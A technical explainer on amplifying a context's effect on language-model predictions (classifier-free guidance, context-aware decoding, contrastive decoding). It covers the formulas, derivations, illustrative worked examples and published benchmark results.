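# Amplifying the difference a context makes to a language model's predictions

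## What does it mean to amplify the difference a context makes?

A language model computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Text placed before a question changes those probabilities. For example, the instruction "respond enthusiastically" will usually make exclamations more probable. Anyone who can see the probabilities can measure the change exactly by running the model with and without the instruction. Researchers also use this difference to control what a model writes. At every word, they compute the difference between the two predictions, multiply it by some number and add it back before the word is chosen. The model then writes roughly what one would expect if the instruction had carried more weight.

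The technique has several names. Classifier-free guidance, a term from image generation, usually means amplifying a whole prompt. Context-aware decoding applies the same operation to a supplied document, such as a news article the model has to summarise. Contrastive decoding is the wider family of methods that choose words by the difference between two predictions. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) include context-aware decoding in this family in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of the field.

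People usually amplify a context's effect because prompting alone can be too weak. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model told to play a six-year-old. When a user asks for the melting point of iron, the model answers 1,538 degrees Celsius. The instruction may well have shifted the probabilities, but not far enough to change the answer.

### From scores to words

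Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit, which can be any positive or negative number. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results, so that everything comes out positive and adds up to 1:

p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

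where z_v is the logit of token v and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Taking logarithms gives log p(v) = z_v − log Σ_u exp(z_u). The last term is the same for every token, so logits are log-probabilities up to one common constant, as Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, points out. Adding 3 to every logit changes no probability. Some of the papers on amplification work with logits and others with log-probabilities, and for the text that comes out the choice makes no difference.

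The model outputs a probability for every token, and a separate decoding rule picks one token from the list. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Aboulalaâ compares sampling to throwing a dart at a line of length 1, cut into pieces as long as each token's probability. Many systems resize the pieces before the throw, for instance by deleting the smallest ones, and amplification also resizes them. The system then adds the chosen token to the text, and the model predicts again.

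In a chat product, the developer has usually written part of that text, called the system prompt, in advance. *Modifying system prompts*, a page of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, defines a system prompt as the initial set of instructions that shapes the model's behaviour throughout a conversation. A context is the text whose effect one wants to study or enlarge. It can be a system prompt, a document or a statement about the user ("I am a toddler").

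### The shift and the amplified score

Suppose a model is partway through an answer. One run has the context in place. A second run has the same question and the same partial answer, with a reference context where the context stood. The reference can be nothing at all, or a default prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant". For each token v, the shift is

shift(v) = log p(v | context) − log p(v | reference)

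A positive shift means that the context made the token more likely. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) ranks a model's vocabulary by this shift for a prompt about a dragon flying over Paris. Such a ranking quickly shows which words a prompt makes more or less likely.

Amplification adds further copies of the shift to the ordinary score:

score(v) = log p(v | context) + α · shift(v)

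The strength α is the number of extra copies, and α = 0 is ordinary decoding with the context. Without the logarithms, the same rule reads

p_α(v) ∝ p(v | context) × [ p(v | context) / p(v | reference) ]^α

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The products on the right do not usually add up to 1, so the decoder has to divide each by their total. This step is called renormalisation, and a small example shows its side effects.

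The instruction "respond enthusiastically" comes from an example by Sanchez and colleagues, but the numbers here are invented. In this example, the first word of the reply can only be "Certainly", "Well" or "Wow".

| | Certainly | Well | Wow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| With the instruction (α = 0) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Shift | −0.34 | 0 | 1.61 |
| Amplified, α = 1 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
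| Amplified, α = 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.93 |

When α = 1, "Wow" has a weight of 0.25 × 5 = 1.25, because it is five times as likely with the instruction as without it. The weight of "Certainly" is 0.50 × (0.50/0.70), or about 0.36, and the weight of "Well" stays at 0.25. The three weights add up to about 1.86, so the probability of "Wow" is 1.25/1.86, or about 0.67.

The odds of "Wow" against "Certainly" are 1 to 14 without the instruction and 1 to 2 with it. At α = 1 they are 3.5 to 1, and at α = 2 they are 24.5 to 1. Each unit of α multiplies the odds by seven, so even a small whole number is a strong setting. "Well" loses most of its probability as α increases, even though the instruction had no effect on it, because its weight stays the same while the total weight grows.

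Without amplification, greedy decoding picks "Certainly" with or without the instruction, so a reader of the output would conclude that the instruction had no effect. Above a strength of about 0.36, it picks "Wow" instead. This is presumably what happens in cases like the six-year-old example, where the context changes the probabilities but not the top choice.

### The shift as pointwise mutual information

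When the reference is no context at all, the shift coincides with an older quantity from information theory. The pointwise mutual information of two events is the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than they would if they were independent:

PMI(v; c) = log [ p(v, c) / (p(v) p(c)) ]

Because the joint probability p(v, c) equals p(c) × p(v | c), the factor p(c) cancels in the pointwise mutual information and leaves log p(v | c) − log p(v), which is the shift. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023), which introduced context-aware decoding, defines the method this way, with every probability also conditional on the user's question and the answer so far. In the example, "Wow" has a pointwise mutual information of 1.61 with the instruction, while "Well" has 0, which means it is independent of the instruction.

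The identity assumes that the run without context gives p(v), the token's overall probability across all the contexts that could have appeared there. But the model computes a prediction for text with no instruction in front, which may differ from p(v). If the reference is a default prompt instead, the shift is the token's association with the context minus its association with the default prompt, so a token that both favour equally gets no boost.

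Pointwise mutual information depends on a ratio of probabilities, which can be very large for very rare events. If the example also included a token whose probability the instruction raised from one in a million to one in ten thousand, that token would still be very unlikely, but its ratio would be 100, compared with 5 for "Wow". At α = 2 its weight would be 0.0001 × 100² = 1, and after renormalisation the decoder would pick it about 13% of the time.

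### Strengths below zero, and the papers' different symbols

α can also be negative. At α = −1, only the reference prediction is left. Values between −1 and 0 weaken the context's effect. At −0.5, for example, "Wow" has a probability of about 0.12, between its 0.05 without the instruction and its 0.25 with it. He, Pandey and colleagues (2024) designed the method in *Context Steering* mainly for statements about the user. They set α to −0.5 in an experiment on classifying the claims that hateful tweets imply.

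At strengths below −1, the decoder moves past the neutral prediction, away from the context. The result is not necessarily the opposite of what the instruction asks for. He and colleagues asked a Llama 2 chat model to explain Newton's second law to someone who "got a D- in elementary school science". At a strength of −3, the model called it "the law of torque" and described rotation. They found that negative strengths had a less visible effect than positive ones, and suspect that an inverted context has no clear meaning.

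Papers use different symbols for the strength, and one of them counts from a different starting point. Sanchez and colleagues begin with the reference prediction and add γ copies of the shift. The prediction with the context already contains one copy, so γ = 1 + α. The sample code on the method's web page, *Stay On Topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, sets "guidance_scale" to 1.5, which is an α of only 0.5. In the example, "Wow" has a probability of 0.45 when α is 0.5 and 0.84 when α is 1.5. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2026) also use the term "guidance scale" in *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization*, but theirs counts only the extra copies, so it equals α.

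| Work | Symbol | Usual reference | Ordinary decoding at | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanchez and colleagues | γ | no prompt | γ = 1 | α = γ − 1 |
| Shi and colleagues | α | no document | α = 0 | same |
| He and colleagues | λ | no statement about the user | λ = 0 | α = λ |
| Dong and colleagues | α | default system prompt | α = 0 | same |
| Li and colleagues | λ | empty or negative prompt | λ = 0 | α = λ |

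The row for He and colleagues follows the equation that defines their method. Under the heading of a probabilistic interpretation, they instead start from the probability without context and raise the ratio to the power λ. That would make λ = 0 mean no context and λ = 1 mean ordinary prompting, which contradicts both the defining equation and their description of the settings. The exponent there should be 1 + λ.

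### One number for the whole prediction

The shift is a separate number for each token. To say how far a context moved a prediction as a whole, researchers mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average shift, weighted by the probabilities with the context:

KL(context ‖ reference) = Σ_v p(v | context) × shift(v)

For the enthusiastic reply, the divergence is 0.50 × (−0.34) + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 1.61, or about 0.23 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It is zero only when the two predictions are identical, and it has no upper limit. It also depends on the direction of comparison. Weighting by the probabilities without the instruction and flipping the signs of −0.34 and 1.61 gives about 0.16 nats.

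The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids both problems because it is the same in both directions and never exceeds the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. It is the mean of each prediction's KL divergence from the average of the two predictions. Here that average is 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, and the KL divergences from it are 0.037 and 0.053, so the JS divergence is about 0.045. The instruction therefore produced around 6% of the greatest possible JS divergence, even though it made one word five times as likely.

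Li and colleagues compute the KL divergence at every token of a response to estimate how strongly the prompt influences it there, and use this to decide which tokens should count most in training. They found that the divergence is commonly large at the first token. Its scale also varied so much with the task, prompt and response length that they ranked the tokens within each response instead of using the raw values. A value like 0.23 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what is typical for the task.

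### What the method needs

Amplification requires two forward passes per token, a forward pass being one run of the model over the text. He and colleagues estimate that this takes roughly twice the computation of ordinary prompting. The decoder appends each chosen token to both versions of the text, so the reference run, which lacks the instruction, continues an answer it might not have started. Once the decoder has chosen "Wow", the reference run is also continuing a reply that opens with "Wow", and it will probably keep that tone. The shift at the second word therefore measures only what the instruction adds beyond the hint from the first word.

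The decoder also needs the token scores from both runs. Dong and colleagues therefore tested only open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can run them. He and colleagues note that a commercial service could also work if it returned log-probabilities. A service that returned them for only the few most probable tokens would reveal the shift only for those tokens. Not all commercial models provide log-probabilities. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* says that the available settings differ between models, particularly the newer reasoning models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted the error message a developer could expect when requesting log-probabilities from the GPT-5 series, which states that reasoning models do not support them.

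Li and colleagues observe that few people who run language models use classifier-free guidance, and limited access may be part of the reason. For models that handle images as well as text, they say another reason is that the technique does not reliably improve the answers.

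## Where does the formula come from, and does it do what it says?

Researchers have arrived at the amplified score in at least three ways. In image generation it follows from Bayes' rule, in dialogue systems it came from a measure of information, and in open-ended text generation it came from comparing a large model with a small one. The derivations hold for a single token. Some papers also give a formula for the probability of whole texts, but it does not describe what a decoder produces when it generates one token at a time.

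### From a classifier to Bayes' rule

Researchers developed guidance for diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. At each step, a neural network estimates the gradient of log p(x), the direction in which to change the pixels of the unfinished image x to make it more probable. A conditional model also receives a label or description c and estimates the gradient of log p(x | c).

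Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, steered diffusion models with a separate classifier trained to recognise the subject of noisy images. At every step they added the gradient of log p(c | x), which points towards images that the classifier would label c with more confidence. By Bayes' rule, p(x | c) is proportional to p(x) × p(c | x), so the gradient should need no multiplier. But without one, the finished images did not look like the right subject, even though the classifier gave them a probability of around 50% of showing it. Multiplying the gradient by a larger number fixed this. Raising the multiplier from 1 to 10 increased precision (a measure of how good the individual images are) from 0.56 to 0.76, but reduced recall (a measure of their variety) from 0.65 to 0.44.

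These figures are for a model trained without labels. A model trained with labels reached a precision of 0.69 without guidance. In theory, the first model should have matched that with a multiplier of 1, but it reached only 0.56. So a large multiplier probably helped partly by making up for errors in the estimates.

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, wanted to get rid of the classifier. It needed its own training on noisy images, and following its gradient resembles an adversarial attack, in which someone alters an image to fool a classifier. High marks on measures that themselves rely on classifiers might then mean little. Their solution was to let the image model act as its own classifier, which takes a few lines of algebra. Classifier guidance aims at the distribution

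p_γ(x) ∝ p(x) × p(c | x)^γ

Bayes' rule gives the classifier's probability in terms of the generator's:

p(c | x) = p(x | c) × p(c) / p(x)

The label c stays the same while x varies, so p(c) is a constant and drops out:

p(c | x) ∝ p(x | c) / p(x)

Putting this into the first line gives

p_γ(x) ∝ p(x) × [ p(x | c) / p(x) ]^γ = p(x | c)^γ / p(x)^(γ−1)

and with γ = 1 + α this becomes

p(x | c) × [ p(x | c) / p(x) ]^α

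The logarithm of the last line is the amplified score when x is the next token and c is the context. *Understanding Diffusion Models* (2022), a textbook-style treatment, does the same rearrangement with gradients.

The derivation also shows that the shift measures how strongly a word indicates that the context was present. Suppose a model wrote half of a set of replies with the instruction "respond enthusiastically" and half without it. In the invented example with three possible first words, "Wow" had a probability of 0.25 with the instruction and 0.05 without. Someone who picked a reply at random and saw that it opened with "Wow" could therefore be 83% sure that the instruction was there. The figure is 42% for "Certainly" and 50% for "Well". Amplification favours the words that most strongly indicate the context, whether or not they are the best way of following it.

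Ho and Salimans show something similar in a small illustration with three overlapping classes of points on a plane. As the strength increased, the points of each class moved farther from the other classes and crowded into smaller regions. Their image models behaved similarly. At 64 by 64 pixels, the Inception score, which is higher when a classifier recognises the images confidently, rose from 53.7 without guidance to 260.2 at α = 4. The FID, a distance between generated and real images, was best at α = 0.1, where it was 1.55, and worsened to 26.2 at α = 4.

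Ho and Salimans noted two limits to their derivation. The difference between a diffusion model's two estimated gradients need not be the gradient of any classifier, and a classifier made by inverting an imperfect generator might not be good. The first problem doesn't arise for language models, because they assign probabilities to a finite vocabulary, so the ratio of a token's probabilities with and without the context always exists. The second still applies, because a poor estimate of either probability can make the ratio inaccurate.

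### Why image models need special training

An image model trained only with labels does not learn what to predict without one, so Ho and Salimans randomly replaced some labels with an empty one during training. Replacing 10% or 20% of the labels worked about equally well, and replacing 50% worked worse. Language models mostly do not need this step because, as Sanchez and colleagues point out, they learn from text windows of limited length and can already continue a passage whose beginning is missing.

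This contrast has exceptions on both sides. *No Training, No Problem* (2024) proposes guiding an ordinary conditional image model by giving the second run a random condition unrelated to the image. Some text models, meanwhile, do need the training. In *Cola2*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a system that first generates a compressed numerical representation of a passage and then turns it into words. Because this representation is not text, the part that generates the words would not normally learn to work without it, so they remove it from some training examples. At generation time, they use guidance to set how closely the words follow the representation.

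### Dull chatbots and mutual information

Before diffusion models became common, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, were trying to fix chatbots that answered nearly everything with "I don't know". Asked how old it was, one of their models ranked that reply first and "Twenty-five" far below it. A generic reply is fairly probable after any message, so it often beats each of the specific ones. They proposed to choose the reply T to a message S that maximises

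log p(T | S) − λ log p(T)

When λ = 1, the score log p(T | S) − λ log p(T) is the pointwise mutual information of message S and reply T. Smaller values of λ correspond to ordinary amplification. Dividing the amplified score by 1 + α leaves the ranking unchanged and gives log p(T | S) − [α/(1 + α)] log p(T), so λ = α/(1 + α). An amplification strength of α = 1 therefore corresponds to λ = 0.5, and α = 2 to λ of about 0.67. As α grows without bound, λ approaches 1 and the ranking approaches one based on mutual information alone.

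Li, Galley and colleagues also applied Bayes' rule, in the opposite direction from Ho and Salimans. It turns their objective into

(1 − λ) log p(T | S) + λ log p(S | T)

The second term is high when the message is easy to guess from the reply. "I don't know" scores low because it could answer almost anything. On Twitter conversations, the subtraction raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human replies, from 4.31 to 4.86. The number of distinct word pairs per generated word rose from 0.107 to 0.175. The Bayes version needs a complete reply to compute p(S | T), so it re-ranked finished candidates. It did better still, with a BLEU score of 5.22 and 0.270 distinct word pairs per generated word.

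Subtracting log p(T) penalises fluent language as well as dull language, and some of the replies were ungrammatical. In theory this should not happen while λ is below 1, because log p(T | S) ought to lower an ungrammatical reply's score more than subtracting λ log p(T) raises it. In practice some ungrammatical replies still scored well because p(T | S) had not penalised them enough. The ungrammatical parts tended to come late in a reply, so Li, Galley and colleagues applied the subtraction only to the first few words.

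Shi and colleagues describe context-aware decoding as a product of experts, a way of combining predictions by multiplying them. One factor is the ordinary prediction with the document, and the other is the exponential of the pointwise mutual information, raised to the power α. In a usual product of experts, every factor is a probability, so a token needs a reasonably high probability from all of them. Here the second factor can be any positive number, and a large enough value can outweigh a low probability from the first. If the document has no bearing on the next token, the second factor is 1 for every token and α has no effect. They also note that their formula has the same form as the one for image guidance.

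### A strong model against a weak one

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, compared two models instead of two prompts. Small language models repeat themselves and drift off topic more than large ones do. Li, Holtzman and colleagues therefore took a model with 13 billion parameters, the "expert", and one with 125 million, the "amateur", and looked for text that maximises

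log p_expert(text) − log p_amateur(text)

In one example, the expert gives much of its probability to "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", both already in the text. The correct continuation, "1961", has a probability of only 0.1, but the contrast strongly favors it. Human judges who compared continuations for coherence preferred this method 2.6 times as often as nucleus sampling, a common method that samples from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total.

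This objective contains only the difference between the predictions, without a separate term for the expert's own score, so it corresponds to letting α grow without limit. It is still closely related to the other derivations. Li, Holtzman and colleagues show that it reduces to the mutual-information objective for chatbots when the amateur is the expert itself with most of the preceding text cut off. Wang and colleagues therefore define contrastive decoding in general by the amplified score, whether the two predictions come from two models, two prompts, or one prompt with and without a document.

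### Rare tokens and the plausibility constraint

Contrastive decoding also has trouble with rare tokens, because their ratios can be very large. In the Hawaii example, the expert gives the nonsensical token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 in a billion. The amateur gives it 8 in a hundred trillion, about 37,500 times less, so "NetMessage" has the highest contrast of all. Including a separate copy of the expert's score would not be enough to rule it out. At α = 2, its weight would be 3 in a billion times 37,500 squared, or about 4.2, while a token on which the two models agree has a weight equal to its probability, which is at most 1.

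With two prompts, a rare token can even become the most likely choice. Suppose the enthusiastic reply could also begin with "Huzzah", which has a probability of 0.00001 without the instruction and 0.001 with it. (The other probabilities would have to shrink very slightly to make room.)

| | Certainly | Well | Wow | Huzzah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.00001 |
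| With the instruction | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| Weight at α = 2 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 6.25 | 10 |
| Probability at α = 2 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Probability at α = 2, with the constraint | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0 |

The instruction makes "Huzzah" a hundred times as likely, and at α = 2 the decoder squares that factor. A word that the model would use once in a thousand replies then opens 60% of them, compared with about 5% at α = 1. A model's estimates are also least reliable for probabilities as small as one in a thousand, because its training data contains few relevant examples.

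Li, Holtzman and colleagues prevent this with a plausibility constraint. It bars every token whose probability under the expert is less than some fraction β of the most probable token's:

keep v only if p(v | context) ≥ β × max_u p(u | context)

They set β to 0.1. (They call it α, which here stands for the strength.) In the table the highest probability with the instruction is 0.50, so the cut-off is 0.05. This excludes "Huzzah", and the other three words go back to the probabilities they had without it.

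The constraint also corrects the opposite mistake, in which a good token scores too low. After the word fragment "unic", both models give the ending "orn" a probability of nearly 0.99. Its log-probabilities under the two models differ by only 0.0006, so by contrast alone "orn" would score below worse continuations. With β = 0.1, the cut-off is near 0.1, and "orn" is the only token that reaches it. Ordinary amplification has much less of this problem because its score also includes the prediction with the context, which strongly favours "orn".

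The constraint works only if the decoder applies it to the prediction before amplification. In their summarisation experiments, Shi and colleagues used nucleus sampling on the prediction after amplification, keeping the top tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. In the example, that would keep "Huzzah", because amplification has made it the most probable word. The constraint can also exclude words that fit the context. If the context raises such a word from 0.001 to 0.03 while the most probable word stays at 0.6, the fitting word remains below the cut-off of 0.06, and the decoder can't choose it at any amplification strength.

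### The formula for whole texts

Everything up to here concerns one token at a time. Sanchez and colleagues also make a statement about complete texts. They multiply the formula over all the tokens and conclude that guidance samples a text w in proportion to

p(w | context)^γ / p(w | no context)^(γ−1)

In *Progress by Pieces*, Park, Jang and colleagues (2025) make the same statement about models that generate images token by token, just after noting that the corresponding belief about diffusion models is generally incorrect. The statement is also incorrect for token-by-token models, because of renormalisation.

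A two-token text is enough to show it. The first token is A or B, each with probability 0.5, with or without the context. The second token is x or y. After A, their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 with the context and 0.5 each without it. After B, they are 0.5 each with or without it. Let γ be 2, which is a strength of 1.

| Text | With the context | Without | Weight (with² / without) | Whole-text formula | Token by token |
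|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A x | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| A y | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B x | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| B y | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 |

Under the whole-text formula, about 62% of the texts start with A. A real decoder has to choose the first token before the rest of the text is generated. The two runs give the same probabilities for that token, so there is no difference to amplify, and 50% of the texts start with A.

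The missing piece is the total by which the decoder divides at each step. After A, the weights of x and y are 0.9²/0.5 = 1.62 and 0.1²/0.5 = 0.02, which add up to 1.64. After B they add up to 1. Dividing by these totals removes the advantage that A would have had, since 1.64/(1.64 + 1) is 0.62. If Z_i stands for the total at step i, the exact relation is

P(w), token by token = [ p(w | context)^γ / p(w | no context)^(γ−1) ] / (Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_n)

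Sanchez and colleagues write "proportional to" at the step where they drop the totals. That would be correct if the totals were the same for every text, but each total depends on the tokens before it.

For γ above 1, Z is at least 1, and it equals 1 only when the two predictions agree completely. A decoder therefore gives less weight than the whole-text formula does to texts in which the context keeps making a difference. For example, if Z is 1.05 at each of a hundred steps in one text and 1 throughout another, the first text's probability relative to the second is lower than under the formula by a factor of about 130.

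Token-by-token guidance doesn't account for how much the context could affect later tokens. If a model is told to talk like a pirate, and two openings are equally likely with and without that instruction, the whole-text formula favours the one that leads to a sentence with more room for pirate talk. Token-by-token guidance keeps the two openings equally likely and amplifies the pirate words only once there is a place for them. A decoder could get close to the whole-text formula by generating many texts and then drawing one with a probability proportional to the product of its totals, but that would take many times the computation.

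The original contrastive decoding method avoids the error but approximates in another way. Li, Holtzman and colleagues call their whole-text objective intractable and break it into scores for single tokens. Because they do not renormalise these scores, the token scores of a text add up to exactly the original objective. However, their search keeps only five partial texts at a time and may drop the best one early.

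### What carries over from the theory of image guidance

For diffusion models, the whole-sample formula fails for a different reason. Guidance combines the two predictions at every noise level, but raising a distribution to a power and then adding noise gives a different result from adding noise first. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, solved a simple example exactly. The data are single numbers from a bell curve around zero, with a variance of 2 without the condition and 1 with it. The whole-sample formula gives a variance of 2/(γ + 1). A sampler that adds fresh noise at each step gives (2 − 2^(2−2γ))/(2γ − 1), and one without fresh noise gives 2^(1−γ). At γ = 5 the variances are 0.33, 0.22 and 0.06. Both samplers produce less variety than the formula gives, and they differ from each other, though they would agree without guidance.

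In a second example, the data form two well-separated clusters, and the condition picks one of them. By the formula, guidance should change almost nothing, because points in the chosen cluster already identify the condition. But guidance still moved the samples away from the cluster's centre.

Bradley and Nakkiran show that, in the limit of very small steps, guidance with fresh noise instead alternates between two operations. A predictor removes some noise as usual, using the condition but no amplification. A corrector then nudges the image, with some randomness, towards the amplified distribution for the current noise level, but with an exponent of 2γ − 1 in place of γ, which doubles the strength from α to 2α. A language model has no equivalent of the corrector, because the decoder writes each token once and does not go back to change it.

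For the sampler without fresh noise, Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derived the exact distribution. It is the whole-sample formula times a correction, which shrinks the probability of an image according to how strongly the two predictions disagreed on the way to it:

exp( −½ γ(γ − 1) × accumulated squared difference between the two gradients )

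The proof relies on noise being removed continuously, so it does not apply to text. The totals Z have a very similar effect, though, because dividing by them also penalises a text when the two predictions disagree along its path. When the predictions are close, the factor is also the same, since log Z is roughly ½ γ(γ − 1) times the average squared relative difference between them.

None of this explains why guidance improves images. Bradley and Nakkiran distinguish two possible explanations. Guidance may distort the distribution in a way that people like, for instance towards tidy pictures of a single object when the training data are cluttered. It may also keep the samples in regions where the model's estimates are accurate. They think both probably happen. The same explanations could apply to text, where an amplified answer could be better because it follows the prompt more closely or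 because it avoids the model's less accurate predictions.

Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Classifier-Free Guidance for Auto-Regressive Image Generation*, studied the image models that most resemble language models, which split an image into tokens and predict them one after another, using the same amplified score as in text. In three such models, greedy decoding without guidance produced almost uniformly coloured images, and decoding from the shift alone produced images with too much texture.

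The cause was a tendency to repeat tokens, which both runs shared. Zhou and colleagues filled the first 20% of an image with copies of one token and let the models continue. The models repeated that token in 55% to 75% of the remaining positions with the prompt, and in 52% to 75% without it. Subtracting one run from the other largely cancels this shared tendency and leaves what the prompt contributed. Zhou and colleagues also proved, for a one-layer model and highly simplified images, that such repetition can occur even when training has succeeded. In that setting, the model repeats the background forever under greedy decoding, while guidance at a suitable strength recovers the correct image.

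The cancelling also happens with text, since it is a property of the subtraction. The 2015 work on chatbots relied on it to cancel "I don't know" rather than a uniform colour. But text may not need it, because Zhou and colleagues trace the repetition to the large plain areas in most pictures, and they start from the observation that language models write good text without guidance.

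## Does amplifying the whole prompt improve a model's answers?

Sanchez and colleagues ran the first broad test of guidance for text in 2023, on 15 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA families. All are old base models, which continue a text and have not been trained to follow instructions.

The evaluation used nine standard tests, mostly with answers of one or two tokens. The reference run received only the last token of the prompt, so the shift reflected the rest of the prompt. The table shows the accuracy in per cent of the smallest and largest LLaMA models without guidance and at α = 0.5. It also shows the number of models whose score rose or fell.

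| Test | Task | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-65B | Rose / fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Last word of a passage | 73.6 → 81.3 | 79.1 → 84.0 | 15 / 0 |
| SciQ | Science exam questions | 66.3 → 75.4 | 95.1 → 96.6 | 15 / 0 |
| ARC (easy) | School science | 52.5 → 58.9 | 79.7 → 84.2 | 15 / 0 |
| HellaSwag | Most sensible ending | 73.0 → 76.9 | 84.1 → 86.3 | 15 / 0 |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 77.4 → 79.8 | 82.3 → 82.6 | 14 / 0 |
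| ARC (challenge) | Harder school science | 41.5 → 43.9 | 55.6 → 59.0 | 11 / 4 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions on a passage | 73.1 → 71.8 | 84.8 → 83.0 | 10 / 4 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia from memory | 56.0 → 52.7 | 73.3 → 71.8 | 6 / 7 |
| Winogrande | Which of two nouns fits a gap | 67.1 → 65.5 | 77.4 → 76.1 | 0 / 15 |

LAMBADA is close to an ideal case for the method. It consists of passages whose last word people can guess from the whole passage but not from the final sentence alone, and amplification favours words that the earlier text makes more likely. With guidance, LLaMA-7B scored higher than PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters that scored 77.9%, although LLaMA-65B did so without guidance.

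Winogrande scores fell for every model, by between 0.8 and 2.7 points, and Sanchez and colleagues do not know why. Some scores also fell on BoolQ and TriviaQA, so the gains were less consistent than they claim. They list only Winogrande and the harder ARC questions as exceptions. On BoolQ, scores fell only for the four LLaMA models, which had scored highest without guidance. On TriviaQA, they fell only for the seven models that had scored highest without it. Guidance therefore helped weak models and hurt strong ones on these two tests, which is a bad sign for its use on better models.

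### Longer answers: arithmetic and code

Sanchez and colleagues also tried guidance on chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt contains worked examples and the model writes out its reasoning before answering. They tested two fine-tuned models, WizardLM-30B and Guanaco-65B, on arithmetic word problems from GSM8K and AQuA. With guidance, more responses ended in an answer a program could read. Accuracy also rose at low guidance strengths but fell above α = 0.5, even though the answers remained readable.

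The likely reason is that the examples in the prompt determine the format, so amplifying the prompt reinforces that format. Correct arithmetic depends much more on the model's ability and on the steps it has already written. Similarly, in a small coding experiment, guidance raised the rate of syntactically valid programs from the 350-million-parameter CodeGen model by 37%.

Valid syntax doesn't make a program correct. HumanEval checks correctness with 164 Python tasks, each described in English and accompanied by tests that the program has to pass. Its usual score, pass@k, is the percentage of tasks for which at least one of k generated programs passes. These are the results for CodeGen-350M:

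| Strength α | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.0 | 17.0 | 22.0 |
| 0.1 | 11.8 | 18.1 | 20.1 |
| 0.25 | 11.4 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| 0.5 | 10.9 | 16.7 | 18.3 |
| 0.75 | 10.3 | 16.0 | 18.2 |
| 1 | 8.6 | 14.6 | 17.6 |

The largest gain in pass@1, 0.8 points, is about one task out of 164, while the loss in pass@100 at α = 1 is about seven tasks. Sanchez and colleagues also tested versions with 2 and 6 billion parameters, but the published results for the two are identical in all 18 cells. That must be a copying error, so neither set is usable.

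Guidance can raise a model's success rate on a single try but lower its chance of solving a task at least once in a hundred tries, because the two scores depend on different tasks. Suppose a model without guidance solves an easy task in 50% of tries and a hard one in 2%. With guidance, it solves the easy one in 60% and never solves the hard one. The average success rate on one try rises from 26% to 30%. Over a hundred tries, the model is almost certain to solve the easy task at least once either way. Its chance of solving the hard one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%, without guidance and zero with it, so the average over the two tasks falls from 93% to 50%.

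Sanchez and colleagues found this pattern in the individual tasks. Many tasks that the model occasionally solved without guidance had a success rate of zero with it. Guidance may therefore suit someone who wants a single answer, but is a poor choice for a system that generates many programs and keeps whichever one passes the tests.

The best strengths for text were below α = 1 in most of the experiments, compared with 2 to 4 for images, though people who compared responses to system prompts preferred α = 2. Sanchez and colleagues suggest possible reasons for the lower strengths, including that predictions with and without the prompt may differ more for text than for images, and that, because of the softmax, changing the highest logit alters the probabilities of all the other tokens.

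### Why guidance is not a lower temperature

The loss of variety also appears in the predictions themselves. Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is:

H = −Σ_v p(v) log p(v)

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. Sanchez and colleagues measured it for Falcon-7B, another base model, on 32,902 examples from P3, a collection of prompted tasks. Guidance lowered the mean entropy from 5.4 to 4.7. If these figures are in nats, the drop is equivalent to going from about 220 equally likely tokens to about 110.

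Lowering the temperature is a simpler way to reduce entropy. Most decoders have this setting, which divides every logit by the same number T before the softmax. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely and unlikely ones less likely, but it never changes their order. Guidance can change the order because it also uses the prediction without the prompt.

In the invented example of the enthusiastic reply, a temperature of 0.5 and a guidance strength of 1 lower the entropy by a similar amount, but they favour different words:

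| | Certainly | Well | Wow | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the instruction | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.04 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.87 |
| Guidance, α = 1 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.85 |

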